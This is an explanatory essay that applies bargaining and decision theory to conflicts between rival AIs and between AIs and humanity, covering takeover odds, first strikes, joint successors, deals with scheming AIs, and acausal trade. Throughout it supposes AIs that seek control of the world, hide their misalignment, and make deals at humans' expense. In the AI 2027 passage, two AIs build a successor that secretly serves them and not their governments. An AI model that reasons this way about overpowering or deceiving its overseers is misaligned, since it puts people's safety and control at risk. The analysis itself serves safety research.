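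An AI can improve its terms without improving its chance of control. The staple AI, which had only a 1/3 chance of winning, would get half the universe under Nash's rule once it could offer to put paperclips in its staples. A better chance of control also doesn't always lead to better terms. In the example with planets and stars, if the contest wastes nothing, Nash's rule gives A all the planets and B all the stars whenever A's chance of control is between 32% and 68%. A could get more only by taking some of the stars, which are worth four times as much to B as to A. A small shift in the odds within that range doesn't change the bargain, so neither AI has a reason to fight over it. But if A's chance rises to 80%, it also gets 37.5% of the stars.

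Critch points out that each side also has a reason to exaggerate what it would get without a deal, since the other side may then offer more. If utility is linear and the contest wastes nothing, B can raise its share from 40% to 50% by persuading A that B's chance of winning is 50% rather than 40%. But if B insists on half the universe and A still correctly believes that its own chance is 60%, their demands add up to 110% and no split can satisfy both.

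## What fighting costs, and why rivals might fight anyway

A contest for control could destroy part of what the rivals are fighting over. When a fight would waste a tenth of the universe's value, Nash's rule gave the paperclip AI (A) 59% of the universe in return for giving up its 60% chance of control. That share is in the middle of the range of splits that both A and the thumbtack AI (B) prefer to a fight. Political scientists have studied such ranges for decades, because their existence makes it hard to explain why wars happen.

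### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that rational states would prefer to a risky and costly war. To see why, suppose a fight destroys a fraction d of the prize and A wins it with probability p. If each AI's utility is linear in its share of the universe, a fight is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Both therefore prefer a split that gives A a share x if

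p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

If p is 60% and d is 10%, fighting is worth 0.54 to A and 0.36 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 54% and 64%. The width of this range always equals d, because the AIs can divide whatever a fight would have destroyed. Even an AI that would almost certainly lose can offer its rival a better deal than fighting. If B had only a 1% chance of winning, A would still prefer any share above 89.1% to a fight, and B would prefer any share above 0.9%.

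The game is therefore not zero-sum. The AIs' utilities add up to 1 if they agree and to 0.9 on average if they fight.

### Wasted effort

Preparing for a fight can waste resources too. In Tullock's contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Suppose effort uses up the same resources that the AIs want for paperclips and thumbtacks, and measure it as a fraction of the prize. A's payoff is then

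e(A) / (e(A) + e(B)) − e(A).

A will increase its effort until a little more would raise its chance of winning by only the amount of effort added, which happens when e(B) / (e(A) + e(B))² = 1. The same condition holds for B with A and B swapped, and the only solution is for each to put in effort worth a quarter of the prize. Their combined effort is worth half the prize, and each expects a net 0.25, compared with the 0.5 each could have taken if neither had armed.

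The waste is similar if the sides are unequal. If A's effort is one and a half times as effective as B's, each spends 24% of the prize and A wins 60% of the time. A's net payoff is 36% of the prize and B's is 16%, so an agreement that prevented the arms race would leave the other 48% to bargain over. Adding rivals increases the waste, because n equal contestants together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is two thirds for three contestants and 90% for ten.

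These results assume that the contestants already have resources worth a large part of the prize to use in the fight. If two AIs are confined to Earth, neither has a quarter of the reachable universe to use up. Each would put everything it had into the contest, but with the earlier figures of 10⁹ paperclips now and 10³⁰ with control, A would be giving up only 10⁻²¹ of the prize. The result that half the prize is wasted better fits a war that has already spread through space, in which each AI burns up galaxies it holds to win others.

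### Whether astronomical stakes make the costs negligible

A war on Earth might destroy every factory and computer that A owns, and the loss would still be tiny compared with what A hopes to win. Delay also loses little. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but if each year of war loses only a billionth of the prize, a ten-year war would lose one part in a hundred million.

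A chance of ruining the whole prize is different because the expected loss grows in proportion to the prize, however large the universe is. If a fight has a probability r of leaving nobody in control, it is worth p(1 − r) to A and (1 − p)(1 − r) to B, so r plays the same role as d.

| Cost of fighting | Fraction of the prize lost | Shares for A that both prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Everything A owns on Earth | 10⁻²¹ | 60%, almost exactly |
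| Ten years' delay | 10⁻⁸ | 60%, almost exactly |
| 1% chance of ruin | 0.01 | 59.4% to 60.4% |
| 10% chance of ruin | 0.1 | 54% to 64% |
| 50% chance of ruin | 0.5 | 30% to 80% |

How much two AIs could save by making a deal therefore depends mainly on how likely a fight is to end with no winner. Humans might shut down both AIs while they fought, or the fighting might destroy the industry that either would need to leave Earth. Such an outcome is probably less likely when one side is far stronger. For this reason, the philosopher Simon Goldstein excludes AIs that vastly outmatch humans from his analysis in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, and compares that kind of conflict to people stepping on ant-hills.

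Even a tiny saving from not fighting gives rivals a reason to agree. But a saving that small leaves almost no room for error, and a bargain can fail in several ways.

### Private information

Fearon concluded that essentially two mechanisms can explain war between rational states. The states may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a bargain.

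Suppose A believes its chance of winning is p, while B believes A's chance is q. A will demand at least p(1 − d) and B at least (1 − q)(1 − d). These demands fit into one universe only if

p − q ≤ d / (1 − d).

If a fight would destroy 10% of the prize, a split can satisfy both rivals only if their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by no more than about 11 percentage points. If A puts its own chance at 60% and B puts A's chance at 45%, they demand 54% and 49.5% of the prize, which add up to more than 100%, so no split can satisfy both. The limit shrinks as fighting becomes less destructive, and is only about one point if a fight would destroy 1% of the prize.

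If A and B disagree about distant planets, their agreement could include a bet that both expect to gain from. Betting on who would win a war is harder, since the obvious way to settle the bet is to fight.

The AIs could try to compare evidence until they agreed, but each gets better terms if the other overestimates its strength. Suppose B knows whether it is strong, with a 50% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. A considers the two equally likely and can make one final offer. A fight would again destroy 10% of the prize.

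- A strong B accepts 45% and a weak B accepts 27%.
- If A offers 45%, B always accepts and A keeps 55%.
- If A offers 27%, it keeps 73% when B is weak. When B is strong they fight, which is worth 45% to A. The average is 59%.

A does better with the low offer, even though it leads to war half the time. In both cases there was a split that each side would have preferred to fighting. *The Causes of War*, a university lecture outline, lists this kind of gamble as the "risk-return trade-off". B cannot solve the problem by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement. Proof might convince A, but providing it can weaken B. If B's strength is that it has found a flaw in A's defences, showing A the flaw would let A repair it.

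### Indivisible prizes

Bargaining could also fail if what the AIs want can't be divided. Two AIs can share galaxies, but perhaps only one can hold the authority that prevents future wars, or each wants a single thing that is worthless in pieces. *The Causes of War* lists shared control and side-payments as possible solutions. With a side-payment, one AI could take the indivisible thing and compensate the other with something else.

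If no compensation is possible, the AIs can draw lots. A lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6, and B the whole prize otherwise, is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Both should prefer this to a fight, which is worth 0.54 and 0.36. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a fight would still be worth 0.54 to it, so it has an incentive to ignore the result. This is why Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the problem with indivisible prizes is really an inability to commit.

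### Shifting power

Suppose A and B agree about everything, including that B is growing stronger. B's chance of winning a fight is 40% today and will soon be 70%. No split they agree to today can bind them later.

After the shift, B can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the universe by fighting, so A can expect at most 37%. A can expect 54% if it fights now, so it attacks, which leaves B with an expected 36%.

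B would like to prevent this by promising A 60% forever. But once B is stronger, it can get 63% by fighting, so it will no longer settle for 40%, and A knows this in advance. Powell describes the general pattern. To avoid a fight, the weaker side must promise the temporarily stronger side at least as much as that side could secure by force. If the weaker side will later grow strong enough to break that promise, the stronger side uses its power while it still has it.

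Small shifts need not cause a war.

| B's later chance of winning | The most A can get later | What A expects from fighting now | Does A have to fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 59.5% | 54% | No |
| 50% | 55% | 54% | No |
| 60% | 46% | 54% | Yes |
| 70% | 37% | 54% | Yes |

The limit is again d / (1 − d), or about 11 points. B may therefore want to stop growing when its chance reaches 50%, provided that A can check that it has stopped. B would then get at least 45% of the universe, which is more than the 36% it expects if A attacks.

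B could also pay A in advance. Suppose a fraction f of the prize's value can be handed over irreversibly before the shift. If A gets all of that and 37% of the rest, it does at least as well as by fighting when

f + 0.37(1 − f) ≥ 0.54,

which requires f to be at least 0.27. Two states dividing a yearly income might manage this. Two AIs on Earth could not, because nearly all the value of the reachable universe lies in the distant future. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational rivals can reliably avoid war if power shifts continuously rather than in jumps. That is less reassuring here, since gradual compensation only works if the declining side can enjoy it along the way.

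### First strikes, prizes that are also weapons, and the price of peace

A large advantage from striking first has the same effect as a shift in power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), discussing Powell's work, explain that a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent. Suppose whichever AI strikes first adds ten points to its chance of winning. A could then expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% from a surprise attack, and B could expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. These add up to 108%, so any agreement would leave at least one of them wanting to attack.

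Splitting resources can itself shift power, because an AI can use computers and energy to fight as well as to make paperclips. Suppose A and B agree on 59% and 41%, and their chances in a later fight are proportional to the squares of their shares. A then has a 67% chance of winning, and fighting is worth 61% to it after losses from the fighting, more than the 59% it accepted. If their chances were proportional to their shares, fighting would be worth only 53% to A and the agreement would hold. Splits are therefore more fragile when a small lead in resources is decisive.

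Keeping the peace can also take a lot of resources. If the AIs had to devote 15% of the universe forever to guarding the border between them, they would lose less in a single war that destroyed 10%. So they might fight even with full information and no prospect of a power shift.

### Inspecting code and building a joint successor

Some writers expect superintelligences, because they are software, to be able to read each other's minds and rewrite their own future motives, which humans and states cannot do. If superintelligence A can read B's program and see that B will keep a promise, A doesn't need a court to enforce it. B could also change its program so that it would still honour the agreement after becoming stronger.

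Software might help with private information too. B could agree in advance to give A better terms if A passed a test of strength, and a temporary AI that both had inspected could run the test and report only the result. Or the AIs could fight a simulated war, or a real one in 1% of the universe, and accept the outcome as binding. At most, they would lose a small part of what a full war would destroy.

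However, the program B hands over for inspection may not be the one it is running. B might have a hidden copy elsewhere with different instructions, and ruling this out could mean searching every computer B owns. That search would reveal B's defences and shift power towards A. To guarantee that neither side was cheating, an inspector might need to control nearly all of both sides' resources, in which case the AIs would have to trust a joint authority before they could start bargaining. Proving what a program will do is also harder when the program is as capable as the AI checking it.

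A joint successor avoids some of this, since both AIs can watch it being built and neither has to prove what it was like before. The remaining danger is the handover. Suppose the successor will give A 59% of the universe and B 41%, and the AIs hand over their forces to it in instalments. B gains by breaking the deal only if its chance of winning rises above 0.41/0.9, or 45.6%. Neither AI will attack partway through if no instalment shifts the odds by more than about 5.5 points in either direction. The successor must also become strong enough to stop both AIs before they lose the ability to stop each other.

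*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes such a handover. In one of its endings, an American and a Chinese superintelligence with different goals design a successor called Consensus-1. New tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1 gradually replace the old hardware. The two governments believe Consensus-1 will keep the peace on their behalf, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs. The scenario describes how the rivals might solve their commitment problem but offers no evidence that they could. The bargain benefits both AIs at the expense of others, as with alliances among three candidates.

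### Races to commit first

An AI that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Suppose A makes itself unable to accept less than 63% of the universe, and B sees this. B's best response is to take the other 37%, because fighting is worth only 36% to it. B could do the same to A by committing to a demand for 45%. If neither commits, they agree on 59% for A and 41% for B. If both commit, their demands add up to 108%, and they fight.

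| | B stays flexible | B commits to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 59%, 41% | 55%, 45% |
| A commits to 63% | 63%, 37% | 54%, 36% |

Each AI wants to be the only one to commit. If they choose simultaneously and neither knows which of them will yield, then in one equilibrium each commits with probability 0.8, so they fight 64% of the time. With smaller demands, they would fight much less often. If A's commitment were to demand 60% and B's 42%, each would commit with probability 0.2, and they would fight 4% of the time.

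Intelligence may not help rivals avoid a fight. An AI that studies its rival before acting might discover that the rival has already committed to a demand, and its best option would then be to yield. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it knows what a reasonable demand would be. That reason is stronger if the AIs can read each other's code, because a commitment gives a rival reason to yield only if the rival can see it.

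One remedy is for B to adopt a policy that leaves A worse off if it demands too much. B could accept a split that gives A 59% and B 41%, but respond to a demand for 63% by fighting with a probability of 0.45. A would then expect 0.55 × 63% + 0.45 × 54% = 58.95% from the larger demand, slightly less than the 59% it could have had peacefully. B doesn't have to move first, as long as A can predict how B will respond.

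The remedy requires the AIs to have almost the same idea of what is fair. If A insists on 60% and B considers 58% fair, B must fight with a probability of about a third to remove A's gain from insisting. The ability to commit therefore solves the problem of broken promises but creates a new way for war to start. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the AIs recognise a common standard of fairness before they commit.

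### War between AIs and humanity

Goldstein applied the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He argued that the usual causes of war would be especially strong in such a conflict.

Both sides would have little information about who would win, because nobody has fought such a war before and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of the chance of winning one. Biological weapons might do nothing to an AI, and cyberattacks might do far more harm to humans than anyone expects. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently. Goldstein suggests that many humans would be certain of victory because they could only imagine AIs as obedient tools. If a fight would destroy a tenth of the prize, those humans would demand at least 90% of it to avoid fighting. An AI that put its own chance of winning at 40% would demand at least 36%,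 so no split would satisfy both.

Power would also shift quickly, as AIs improved with more data and computing power or helped to design their successors. Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from becoming stronger. Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and one that humans allowed to improve itself would be stronger.

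Goldstein is also concerned about escalation. Human enemies have often limited their wars by stopping at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. He gives these payoffs for a choice between total and limited war.

| | AIs fight a limited war | AIs fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

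Each side does best to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A shared boundary could create that confidence, but AIs might have no equivalent of human cities, civilians or territory. Goldstein's proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, territory for AIs and a role for them in democratic institutions. The cap follows most directly from the bargaining model, for the same reason that B was better off when it stopped growing at 50%. Territory may not matter much to software.

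Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of how many AIs would survive a conflict the polarity problem. They describe a race between a leading AI and a follower, which is an extreme case of shifting power because the leader's chance of victory drops from near certainty as soon as the follower's defence is ready. The follower might offer almost everything to avoid an attack, but the leader has no reason to expect the follower to keep that bargain once it can defend itself.

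Someone who expects the lag to last months, but attack or defence to take only days, might put the chance of a single winner at 0.92 or more. Attackers have the advantage at low levels of investment because an attacker and a defender who can each find only one flaw in the defender's systems will probably find different ones. With enough investment, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws. Two superintelligences that invested heavily in defence might therefore reach a stable balance that weaker AIs could not.

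Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humans would be safer with several surviving AIs than with one. If each AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably be hostile, while a large population would include some allies. They add that humans could become civilian casualties if the survivors kept fighting. Rival AIs indifferent to those casualties would ignore them when comparing a deal with a war.

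### Trading with misaligned AIs

Several writers have proposed that developers offer deals to AIs whose goals differ from their own. *Agenda*, a 2026 post on the infrastructure such deals would need, gives the example of an AI with a 20% chance of taking over the world. At present, its best option may be to try. It could instead reveal itself and propose that humans take 80% of the future and leave it 20%. If the developers then showed that, given their defences, its real chance was only 5%, its share would shrink accordingly.

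Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over if it tries, and humans otherwise keep control. If utility is linear and the attempt does no damage, an 80–20 split in the humans' favor is worth exactly as much to each side as the gamble. If the attempt also had a 10% chance of destroying the world, leaving humans a 70% chance of keeping control, both sides would gain from any deal that gave the AI between 20% and 30%.

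The post's main suggestion for handling private information is a "negotiation box". Each side sends an AI delegate to a secure environment, the delegates publish whatever terms they reach, and the developers then erase the delegates' memories. *Agenda* also points out that an AI will accept less in a deal if better safety measures make it less likely to succeed by force.

Humans and an early AI can also both gain by cooperating against a later AI. Suppose the early AI has a 5% chance of control, a later AI with different goals has 35% and humans have 60%. If the early AI's help would cut the later AI's chance to 15%, humans could promise the early AI 10% of the future and still expect 75% themselves. This bargain would be impossible if the two AIs had the same goals, because the early AI would lose at least as much from the later AI's reduced chance as it gained from humans.

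Even a deal on these terms could fail for several reasons.

| Barrier | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to gain | An AI wants far more than a company can give | Trade with AIs whose goals are cheap to satisfy |
| The AI doubts the humans | It suspects the offer is a test, or expects them to seize its payment | Immediate payments that nobody can reverse |
| The humans doubt the AI | They can't tell whether its safety research is sound | Buy evidence that they can check at once |

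These problems compound. If the early AI saw only a 50% chance that humans would keep their promise of 10%, the promise would be worth 5% to it, no more than its chance of control. A larger promise might make up for this, but no AI company has the authority to promise galaxies, and the AI may trust a larger promise less.

Redwood Research's 2025 proposal, *Making deals with early schemers*, identifies credible commitment as the fundamental difficulty. It suggests donating the AI's payment to a foundation that would promote the AI's interests. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies deals at Redwood Research, says that developers have a strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing their misalignment, so AIs will be wary of any offer. Developers also often test AIs in fictional scenarios, which makes a real offer hard to recognise. One proposed solution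 is a special "honest" tag that companies would use only for genuine offers.

Transformer also reported an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But the donation changed its behaviour no more than a simple offer to bring its objection to Fish, so there is little sign that payment itself made the difference.

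Rewards could encourage the behaviour they are meant to expose. If developers paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI had schemed against them, an AI might scheme so that it had evidence to sell.

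## Rivals that win in different universes

The contests described so far take place in a single universe, where the paperclip AI (A) and the thumbtack AI (B) could split the resources but could not both control all of them. If there are many universes, A could control everything in some of them and B everything in others.

### How a chance becomes a share

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Suppose that such events will decide who gains control, and that A wins in 60% of the branches that start from today, counted by weight because some branches carry more weight than others. A's 60% chance of control is then also a 60% share of control across those branches.

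If each AI wants as many of its products as possible across all branches, the two are just as opposed as before, because B loses every branch that A gains.

Having many branches changes the risk. Suppose A's utility is the square root of its total share across all branches. Winning 60% of them gives it a utility of √0.6, or 0.77, without any agreement. In a single universe, it would need a split to get that much. But if A instead takes the square root of its share in each branch and averages the results, winning some branches outright is no better than the gamble in a single universe, and A still needs a split to reach 0.77. So whether A gains from a split depends on whether diminishing returns apply to its total share or to its share of each universe.

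A candidate's estimated chance of winning can differ from the share of branches in which it wins. Someone who has never looked up the trillionth digit of pi might put the chance that it is odd at 50%, but it is odd either in every branch or in none. If the winner depends on a fact like this, such as how hard it is to give an AI human values, the same candidate might win in almost every branch.

### Trading without contact

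When A and B divided a single universe, both gained if A took the planets and B took the stars, because A valued the planets at 0.8 and the stars at 0.2, while B valued them the other way around. The same trade would benefit both across branches if the winner in each branch used the planets for paperclips and the stars for thumbtacks.

A and B can't communicate across branches, so they can't sign a contract. Acausal trade is an exchange between agents in this position, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* explains that such agents can't rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. They cooperate only because each can somehow predict the other's behaviour very well.

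Suppose A has won in its own branch and predicts that B will leave the planets for paperclips in the branches B has won, but only if A leaves the stars for thumbtacks. A loses 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 by giving up the stars and gains 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 from the planets in B's branches, so it makes the exchange. B reasons in the same way about A.

Each agent must also consider whether the other exists at all. Stuart Armstrong's introductory post *Acausal trade* imagines agents in separate rooms who never meet. Each exists only with some probability, and each can give up some of its own utility to help another. Suppose that giving another agent x units costs the giver x²/2, so that each further unit costs more, and that each agent thinks the other exists with probability q. If both follow the same policy, each expects to gain

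q × x − x²/2,

which is largest when x = q and then equals q²/2. Halving q therefore cuts the gain to a quarter, because the partner is half as likely to exist and each agent also gives half as much.

### Would a winner honour the trade?

By the time A can hand over any stars, it knows it has won. Its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between acts, determines whether it still has a reason to hand them over.

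Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* poses a simple version of the problem. Omega, an imaginary perfect predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying beforehand.

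LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* compares the answers of three theories.

- Causal decision theory judges an act by what it brings about. Paying brings about only the loss of $100, so you should refuse.
- Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence for. You have already seen the coin land tails, so paying is not evidence that you will receive $10,000, and you should refuse.
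- Updateless decision theory chooses the policy that would have looked best before you learned anything, and then follows it. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, so you should pay.

A symmetrical version is closer to a trade between winners. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the opposite result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while someone who always refuses gets nothing.

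Acausal trade is easier for A to accept than Omega's deal if the branches where B won are real, because A then gives up stars for planets that actually exist. If A follows evidential decision theory, it might honour the deal as long as it doesn't know what B did, because its own choice is evidence about B's. But Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* points out that agents who follow this theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, so learning more can reduce their power. If A follows causal decision theory, it would refuse, because nothing it does with its own stars affects another branch.

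If A won because of a mathematical fact, there may be no branches in which B won. Only an updateless A would still give up the stars in return for planets it would have received if mathematics had been different.

### The price of a planet

Most writing on such trades concerns humans and an AI that has escaped their control. Suppose humans win in a fraction q of branches and the paperclip AI wins in the rest. The AI could spare Earth where it wins, and humans could give it y planets in each branch where they win. If the AI's utility is linear in planets, the deal changes its average holding by

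q × y − (1 − q).

The AI therefore accepts if

y ≥ (1 − q) / q.

If humans value an inhabited Earth as much as h empty planets, the deal changes their average utility by h × (1 − q) − q × y, so they would be willing to give the AI up to h times the minimum number of planets it would accept.

| Share of branches where humans win | Least the AI accepts, in planets | Most humans would pay if h = 1,000 |
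|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 4,000 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 250 |

If humans' share of branches rises from 20% to 40%, they have twice as many branches, and the minimum they must give the AI in each falls from 4 planets to 1.5. That reduction hardly matters to the AI, because a few planets are tiny compared with a reachable universe of perhaps 10²² stars. The AI therefore has almost as much reason to fight for each extra branch as it would without the deal.

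Humans might feel differently. Suppose they value their own control at 1, the loss of everything at 0, and a future in which the AI takes the universe but spares Earth at 0.9. Each percentage point of branches that the AI gains lowers the value they get by 0.01 without a deal, but by only 0.001 with one, because they then lose only the distant galaxies. The deal raises their value overlap with the AI from 0 to 0.9 but leaves the AI's overlap with them close to 0, so only the humans have much less reason to fight.

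### The argument that such trade is zero-sum

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a post from April 2025, argues that trade with an updateless paperclip AI is zero-sum. To persuade the AI to leave room for happy humans in one place, humans must give it more paperclips somewhere else, so every deal results in more paperclips and fewer happy humans in total. The post says the same of selfish people who count how many copies of themselves survive, because the survivors would need fewer resources to copy themselves than to trade for the lives of those the AI would kill.

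Adding the two sides' gains shows when the argument works. Measured in planets, they come to

[q × y − (1 − q)] + [h × (1 − q) − q × y] = (h − 1) × (1 − q).

The payment y cancels out because it only moves planets from one side to the other. If h = 1, meaning humans value every planet equally, the game is zero-sum. In practice both sides would lose, since finding a partner and checking its behaviour would use some resources.

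But if an inhabited Earth is worth more to humans than an empty planet, both sides can gain. With q at 20% and h at 10, the total gain is 7.2 planets per branch. If humans gave the AI 20 planets in each branch they control, both would be better off.

So among humans, the argument applies only to those who want as many happy people as possible and don't mind whether these are the people already alive on Earth or new people on another planet. Most people do mind, and wouldn't think a new colony in one universe makes up for the deaths of everyone they know in another. But the argument does apply to A and B if all resources are equally useful for paperclips and thumbtacks. Neither has an Earth it wants its rival to spare, so they can gain only from differences like the one between planets and stars.

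The post makes an exception for an AI that follows causal decision theory. Distant updateless AIs might otherwise offer more than humans for such an AI's help, but they have no motive to make it an offer because it would never look for them. The only offers would therefore come from humans who promised to simulate and reward it.

### Matolcsi's proposal

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) makes a proposal of that kind. If humans build a superintelligence that shares their values, they would later use some of their resources to simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. In some simulations, an AI would take over, unable to tell that its world was simulated.

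The simulators would then watch what it did. To pass, the AI must prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs and then change its own code so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that passes gets 10 planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

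An AI that takes over the real world would face the same choice without knowing whether it was in the real world or a simulation. If it assigns probability s to being in such a simulation, sparing Earth gains it 10 planets with probability s and loses it one with probability 1 − s. It should spare Earth if s is more than 1/11, or about 9%. This reasoning also works for a causal AI, since in the simulation its own behaviour would cause the reward.

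Matolcsi considers the scheme equivalent to acausal trade between worlds where humans win and worlds where they lose. He would adjust the number of simulations and the size of the reward to humanity's chance of success. The price formula still applies to an AI that cares about its total number of paperclips. If humans win in 1% of branches, they must give the AI at least 99 planets in each of those branches. Ten simulations with a reward of 10 planets each would be just enough, as would a thousand with a reward of a tenth of a planet each.

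The payments would vary with how well the AI behaved.

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans free on Earth | 10 planets, less a deduction for each person it kills while taking over |
| Permanently spares only some humans, or keeps everyone as software | 2 planets |
| Also improves Earth in ways humans approve of | 10 extra planets |

An AI that only wanted to survive might give up far more than a planet. Matolcsi proposes guaranteeing its survival if it hands power to a successor with human values, but giving it only a 50% chance of survival if it just spares Earth.

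He also admits that an AI's real loss might be from delay, because the fastest way to start conquering space might be to turn all of Earth into a factory. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, even if aliens are expanding towards us. At q = 20%, humans would have to give up four times that fraction, and he thinks that people who care about their families would readily give up a ten-millionth.

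The deal can affect what the winner does with Earth, but it hardly changes how the candidates fight, so it would do little to protect people during the takeover. If killing a billion people made an AI slightly more likely to win, its average gain would outweigh the loss of however many planets the simulators might deduct.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had earlier argued that clever decision theory would not save humanity from a hostile AI. Matolcsi answered several of his objections, including that someone can give humans a 20% chance of winning without thinking they win in 20% of branches. Soares suspected that the result is nearly the same in all branches. If victory requires 75 independent quantum coincidences, each with even odds, humans win in about one branch in 4 × 10²². They would then have to give the AI about 4 × 10²² stars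 for each star it gave up, which is more than they would have.

Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so low. He also sees no reason to count only branches that start from the present. Branches that split off 200 years ago could contain civilisations similar enough to make the same deal, and some might be much better prepared.

Humans could give the AI enough planets unless outcomes were extremely correlated between branches. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the problem is easy and humans win in 99% of branches, and an 80% chance that it is hard and they win in 0.25%. Their overall chance of winning is still 20%. If the AI learns that the problem is hard, the minimum number of planets it would accept rises from 4 to 399, which humans could easily give.

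If humans would win nowhere in the hard case, the deal depends on updateless reasoning by both sides. The AI would have to spare Earth in return for resources it would have received if the problem had been easy. Humans who found the problem easy would have to give up resources for Earths that would have needed saving if it had been hard. Soares compared such a deal to letting a lifelong smoker with a large tumour join a cancer insurance pool. One answer is that a ten-year-old who hasn't started smoking could join the pool, and an updateless agent chooses as if it were still that ten-year-old.

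*Karma Tests* proposes simulations for this case. The simulators would edit the minds of the beings inside so that they believed false mathematics that seemed to prove they were bound to win. An AI that had won for what looked like mathematical reasons could then never be sure those reasons were sound. The proposal is meant to persuade such an AI to devote a billionth of the universe to weaker beings. In a comment, Matolcsi agreed that such deals are worth trying eventually, but thought an AI might have no idea what beings with different mathematics want. He would start with a smaller group, such as the winners in branches that have split since ChatGPT came out, and widen it gradually.

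Soares also objects that survivors wouldn't know whom to pay. Perhaps humans win in 1% of branches, a paperclip AI in another 1%, an AI that builds giant gold obelisks in another 1%, and so on. If humans paid each kind of AI in proportion to how often it wins, the total price would still be (1 − q)/q, however many kinds there were. But if only a tenth of the payments went to AIs that win anywhere, the price would be ten times as high.

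Matolcsi replied that survivors don't need to guess correctly if they use simulations. If a paperclip AI is in the real world and a corkscrew AI is in a simulation, and neither can tell which world it is in, both would give up a planet for a good chance of ten. Soares answered that an AI could examine its own goals and history and estimate how likely each kind of world was to produce them. If the simulators have to guess among 2ᴺ equally plausible AIs, any particular one has only about a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of appearing in a given simulation, and they don't have the resources to simulate them all. The dispute is over whether a young AI could distinguish a real history from one that a far more advanced civilisation had invented. Matolcsi thinks it could not, which seems reasonable for an AI that has only just taken over, but less so for one that has had time to study the question.

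Soares also expected other bidders, since the AI might be in a simulation whose creators reward it for making corkscrews, or for pursuing its own goals as well as possible. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of humans are the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment in human history. They would also have an advantage in any auction, because a bidder who wants corkscrews can use almost any planet, while humans want Earth. This advantage helps only if the AI can tell which bidders exist.

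Finally, Soares guessed that the survivors would rather keep their planets, because one large civilisation is more than twice as good as two half its size. Matolcsi replied that only a small minority need to give up planets, and promised to be one of them.

### Cooperation based on similar reasoning

Oesterheld's approach in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* does not need simulations, or even a particular partner. It starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives every other player $2, and defecting gives the player $5. Each player gets $5 if they all defect and $38 if they all cooperate.

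Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But if the players reason alike, choosing to cooperate is evidence that the others will too. On this view, cooperating is better if it raises the probability that each of the other 19 players cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

Oesterheld considers two agents in distant parts of a very large universe. One wants only to reduce suffering, but there is very little left where it lives. It can produce either one more unit of value by its own standards or 100 units for agents who care about things like art and science. The other agent wants a more interesting world and has already made its own part of the universe about as interesting as it can, but it could relieve a lot of suffering with few resources. If the two reason alike and each helps the other's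 cause, both gain.

Two rivals that win in different universes can cooperate without either knowing that the other exists. A rival may have reason to help an agent that can't help it in return, because its choice may be evidence about the choices of others that can. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, a goal much like that of a joint successor.

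This idea is now usually called "evidential cooperation in large worlds", or ECL. It works only for agents who care about what happens far away and whose choices are correlated. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* notes that this correlation weakens as the agents become less alike.

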